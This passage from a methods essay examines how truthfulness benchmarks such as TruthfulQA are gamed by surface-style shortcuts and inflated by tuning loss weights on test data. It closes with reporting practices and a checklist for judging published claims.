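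In response, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (Lin, Chua and Evans, 2025) introduced a version with one true and one false answer per question, matched in length and format where possible. The paper argued that past results were probably valid, because nearly all models scored higher with two options than with the original five or six. If the extra options had given useful hints, capable models should have scored higher with more options.

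That argument is weaker than it looks, because guessing is easier with two options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 80% with two options and 68% with five. Even if it could always rule out two of the five, it would score only 73%. So the comparison suggests that models probably don't rely heavily on the shortcut, but they could still use it moderately. The comparison is also weak evidence about models that someone has tuned on the benchmark, and Lin, Chua and Evans recommend the new version because future models may exploit the old one.

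The new version of TruthfulQA has shortcuts too. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the answer pairs from half of the questions, with the questions removed. On the other half, it picked the true answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They caution that a model that sees the question may not use such shortcuts. Still, the result shows that fine-tuning on part of TruthfulQA can teach a model to recognise the style of its true answers, and that a random split of the benchmark won't reveal this.

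Some of the differences in style between true and false answers are easy to see. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that 25% of the true answers in the two-option version open with a negation such as "No", against 6% of the false ones. The study's classifier used six surface features, including negation, hedging and length, and distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time.

Based on those two percentages, a model that always picked the answer opening with a negation, and guessed when both or neither did, would score 59.5%. If a model is guessing on a fifth of the questions and a new λ makes it lean toward "No" on those, its score would rise by about 2 points, assuming those questions follow the same pattern as the rest. That gain is as large as the one expected by chance from picking the best of 20 settings, and it would persist across any number of new seeds and random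 splits.

*Judging by the Cover* also tested whether training on the benchmark teaches classifiers to rely on surface features. It used 131 questions on which the false answer has the features that usually mark a true one. A Llama-3.2-3B classifier trained on the full benchmark got 26.7% of them right, well below chance. When trained on a cleaned set of 476 pairs, it got 45.0%. Accuracy on these questions rose significantly for five of the nine kinds of classifier tested. Accuracy on a separate set of ordinary factual questions didn't change by more than the noise.

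On the cleaned pairs, the six-feature classifier is 52.2% accurate, little better than guessing. The rankings of 14 open-weight models on these pairs and on the full benchmark have a correlation of 0.915. This is reassuring for comparisons between quite different models, but models in a sweep are closer together, so a small stylistic advantage could more easily change their order. Anyone with saved answers to the two-option version can rescore them on the 476 pairs, without running the models again, and check whether the same λ still scores highest.

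### Whether gains carry over to other questions

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest test of transfer. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on true answers to 80% of TruthfulQA and tested it on the remaining 164 questions. They also tested it on 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark, BigBench, after removing any that resembled TruthfulQA's.

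| Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, automatic judge | 39.0% | 74.4% | 35.4 |
| TruthfulQA, human raters | 31.7% | 58.0% | 26.3 |
| BigBench misconceptions, human raters | 54.2% | 59.4% | 5.2 |

The automatic judge overstated the gain from fine-tuning by 9 points. It already scored answers higher than the human raters did, and the gap widened after fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues found that the judge agreed closely with people, but they tested it on models that existed before the benchmark. Fine-tuning on TruthfulQA may have taught Alpaca a style of answer that the judge tends to accept. Choosing λ with this judge could select for the same style.

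Most of the gain that the human raters confirmed also failed to appear on BigBench. This may be partly because Alpaca started higher there and had less room to improve. The set also has only 83 questions. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of them, the set can reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more, so the true gain could be well above 5 points or close to zero. But the set did show a large drop, to 30.7%, when Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on false TruthfulQA answers instead.

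Within TruthfulQA, the improvement carried over to new topics. Models trained without one group of categories, such as stereotypes and superstitions, did nearly as well on that group as models trained on every category. Joshi and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning brings out a general "truthful persona" in the model. The same result would follow if the model had learned to reject the premise of a question, and they note that many TruthfulQA questions have false premises and that "no" is often correct. Leaving out topics can't separate the two explanations when all the topics share a style. Questions to which the surprising answer is "yes" would separate them better.

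Preference tuning for factuality has a similar record. Annotators or an automatic scorer mark which of several completions is more factual, and the model learns to prefer those. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) took models tuned with several such algorithms and tested them on datasets unlike the training data, where factuality either rose very little or fell. To find out why, they compared token probabilities before and after tuning, and concluded that the tuning had changed the models too little on unfamiliar prompts.

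This suggests that a sweep can mislead if the tuning changes how a model writes biographies but hardly affects its answers to other factual questions. The in-domain score could then level off at a λ that is still too weak to change anything elsewhere. A larger λ may not help, since it may only strengthen habits in the same narrow domain. Yuan and colleagues improved results both in and out of domain by adding preferences about individual facts to the usual preferences about whole paragraphs, which changes what the model learns from.

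### How papers choose their settings

*Inference-time intervention* changes a model's activations, not its parameters, while the model generates text. It shifts the outputs of K attention heads, which are small components of each layer, in directions associated with true answers. Increasing the strength of the shift, α, can make answers more truthful but can also damage the text, so choosing α is much like choosing a loss weight.

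*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) describes choosing K and α on TruthfulQA itself, with 5% of the questions for training and 5% for validation. The researchers aimed to balance performance and invasiveness, not simply to get the highest score. They selected the heads and directions by two-fold cross-validation, fitting them on one half of the questions and testing on the other.

Tuning on 5% of TruthfulQA is more careful than tuning on the whole benchmark, but 5% is only about 41 questions. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is 7.7 points, so the validation set could identify only very bad values of K and α. Two-fold cross-validation tests every question once, so the 82 or so questions used to set K and α probably count toward the final result. Even if tuning inflated accuracy on them by 10 points, the overall score would rise by only 1 point. The larger limitation is that the heads,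 directions and strength all come from TruthfulQA, so the cross-validated score measures how well the method works on questions of that kind.

*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) restores honesty after fine-tuning by returning some of a model's neurons to their original values. It uses a ratio of 0.5 for the share of neurons restored within a layer and 0.4 for the share of layers. The main text doesn't say which data were used to choose these ratios. It shows sweeps of both on two of the five honesty benchmarks used for the main results, so they may have been chosen on test data. However, the paper puts the best layer ratio at around 0.3, so 0.4 isn't simply the value that performed best in that sweep.

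Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, compared five losses for training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The two plain losses had no extra settings. For each of the other three, they openly report the best result from four, five or six settings in the main table. They split each dataset into three parts, for training the weak model, training the strong model and final testing. They list no separate set for choosing the settings, so they seem to have used the test data.

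Selection bias matters more when the gain is small. The harmlessness and helpfulness test sets have 4,000 examples each. At 96% accuracy and a correlation of 0.7 between settings' scores, the best score among four equally good settings should be about 0.2 points too high. When a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model supervised a 14-billion-parameter one, the paper's new loss scored 96.08% on harmlessness, against 96.03% for the ordinary loss. Selection alone could easily produce that difference. On helpfulness, with a 7-billion-parameter supervisor, a loss with five settings scored 70.85%, against 67.90% for the ordinary loss. Selection should account for only about half a point of that gain.

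The confidence loss from Burns and colleagues had six settings, the most of any loss, so selection should have helped it most. It still scored below the ordinary loss in five of the six harmlessness comparisons. Choosing the best setting on the test set can only have helped it, so this negative result is more convincing than a narrow win would have been. Xu and colleagues call their own loss easier to tune, but they don't report the scores for the other settings, which readers would need to check that claim.

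In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied ways to get true answers from Chinese models trained to censor political topics. They tuned each technique's settings, including the layer and strength of activation steering, on 10 questions, then ran only the best configuration on 90 separate test questions. An appendix reports the development results for every configuration. Ten questions are far too few to rank similar configurations, so some techniques may have ended up with poor settings and scored lower than they could have. But a noisy choice doesn't inflate the test score, and understating a technique is the safer mistake when claiming an improvement.

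Berti-Equille compared ways to combine answers from 13 question-answering systems, splitting each dataset at random into two halves 40 times. Methods with a setting to tune were tuned on the labels in one half, and every method was scored on the other. The main table marks which versions of the new method used labels for tuning. On MMLU, the new method scored 75.1% when its threshold for treating systems as related was tuned, and 71.6% when the threshold was fixed in advance. On TruthfulQA, the scores were 62.9% and 61.5%, both below the 65.0% from a simple majority vote. Reporting only the tuned version on MMLU would have made the method look much better.

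Repeated splits reuse the same questions, so scoring 50 of the study's 100 TruthfulQA questions in each of 40 splits doesn't provide 2,000 independent test results. Berti-Equille used a significance test that corrects for the overlap. Shuffling or erasing the true answers didn't change the label-free versions' predictions. Any method described as needing no truth labels should pass this check when it covers the whole procedure, including the choice of λ.

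### Is reusing a test set really so harmful?

Experience from other fields suggests that reusing a benchmark does limited damage. Researchers had compared image classifiers on the ImageNet benchmark for years before Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar collected new test images in 2019, following the original procedure. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, but the models kept nearly the same order, and improvements on the old images carried over to the new ones. In the same year, Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and final scores in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little overfitting in most.

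This evidence is relevant to sweeps partly because similar models make similar errors, which limits how much chance can inflate the best score. A researcher who compares six values of λ on all of TruthfulQA, with d around 5%, should expect an excess of only about 0.7 points, which is too small to erase a 15-point gain.

But ImageNet's usual evaluation set has 50,000 images, about 61 times as many as TruthfulQA has questions, so the same amount of reuse inflates TruthfulQA scores through luck by about eight times as much, if accuracy and correlation are similar. Kaggle also keeps the data for the final ranking hidden until the competition ends, whereas TruthfulQA's answers are public and may be in a model's training data. And gains between neighbouring loss weights are often only a few points, so inflation that would hardly matter in a large improvement can account for most of the gain.

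The ImageNet result is also about how models rank, while truthfulness claims are often about absolute scores. A drop of more than 11 points that leaves the ranking unchanged would be harmless to someone choosing between models, but it would matter a great deal to someone who had promised that at most 20% of answers would be false. New images collected by the original procedure also can't show whether the benchmark measures the right thing. The fall from a 26-point gain on TruthfulQA to a 5-point gain on BigBench is more relevant to that question, despite the small samples.

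For a modest sweep of similar models, luck probably inflates the best score by a point or two. The mismatch between the benchmark and truthfulness in general could cause a much larger error, and we can learn almost nothing about its size from the evidence on images and competitions.

### Reporting a tuned weight

**Nested splits** keep lucky selection from inflating the reported score. The researcher divides the benchmark into five parts, picks the λ that scores highest on four of them, and records that model's score on the fifth. The researcher repeats this with each part held out in turn, then averages the five recorded scores. In the example of 20 equally good settings, the result should be 60% on average instead of 61.75% or 63.2%.

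If the models never trained on benchmark questions, this takes no extra training, because the researcher can score every model once and do the rest in a spreadsheet. If they did train on some, each part needs its own sweep, with that part's questions left out of training. Either way, near-duplicate questions should stay in the same part. The average describes the procedure for choosing λ rather than any one λ, since different parts may favour different weights. If the five choices are 0.03, 1, 0.1, 0.03 and 0.3, the researcher should report that the data can't identify a best value.

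A second benchmark can test whether the gains from the chosen λ extend beyond the first benchmark, which no split of the first can do. The researcher fixes λ, the prompt and the scoring rule, then runs the second benchmark once and reports the result whatever it is. If the researcher adjusts λ after a disappointing score, the second benchmark has become a selection set, and the final test requires a third benchmark.

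The second benchmark should differ from the first in format, question style and judge. Some obvious candidates have worse shortcuts than TruthfulQA. The six-feature classifier in *Judging by the Cover* reached an AUROC of 0.973 on HaluEval QA, a set for detecting invented answers, mostly because of answer length. It reached 0.715 on TruthfulQA. A λ that changes answer length could score very well on a set like HaluEval QA without making the answers more truthful.

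A model that has to write its own answer can't take shortcuts based on comparing the options. Chandak and colleagues recommend having a second language model check whether each written answer matches a known correct one. On mathematics questions, even a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.97 for agreement with the true grades, where 1 is complete agreement. A much larger model that judged the answers without a reference scored 0.72, and the multiple-choice version of the test scored only 0.26. Matching is harder when many answers could be true, so truthfulness questions need to be specific enough to have a clear reference answer.

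The paper should report **the full sweep**, including the runs that failed. A table of results for every λ and seed shows whether scores stay high at nearby weights or only at the chosen one. Publishing which questions each model got right is even more useful, because readers can then calculate d, estimate the effect of luck, repeat the nested splits, and rescore the models if someone later finds errors in the benchmark.

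Baselines should get the same tuning budget as the new method, on the same selection data. At a correlation of 0.7, the best of 20 settings is expected to score about 0.7 points higher than the best of 5, even if all the settings are equally good. Shi and colleagues, for instance, tuned the amount of training data for their baselines when they compared efficiency. If a baseline has no settings to tune, the researcher can give it extra seeds or report the average for both methods, with λ chosen on separate data.

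A single count should include every use of truth labels. Training, choosing λ and the final test all belong in it. It's easy to forget the labels used to decide when to stop training, which layer to probe, which direction counted as "true", which prompt to use, or which failed version of the method to abandon. If λ was borrowed from an earlier paper, the count should also include the labels used to tune it there.

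If a paper reports its label counts, such as "300 labelled questions for choosing λ, 50 for stopping, and 817 used once for the final test", readers can judge whether the method would work without labels. They can also compare methods fairly, because someone with the same 350 labels could have used them for training or for testing a simpler method. If the paper claims that a model stays below a fixed rate of false answers, the final labels can also support a test with a stated error guarantee.

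### Checking a published claim

1. Find out which data chose λ. If the paper doesn't say, treat the score as oracle selection.
2. Count the settings and seeds, including those for the baseline. Then compare the reported gain with the excess expected from luck.
3. Look for the neighbouring weights. A gain at a single λ may depend on batch size, answer length or one lucky run.
4. Check the number of declined answers and the informativeness score next to the truth score.
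5. See who judged the answers, and whether people checked the judge on the tuned model as well as the original.
6. Look for a result on a different kind of benchmark, run after the researchers had fixed λ, with enough questions to detect the claimed gain.
7. Add up the truth labels used at every stage. A method isn't label-free if labels chose its weight.
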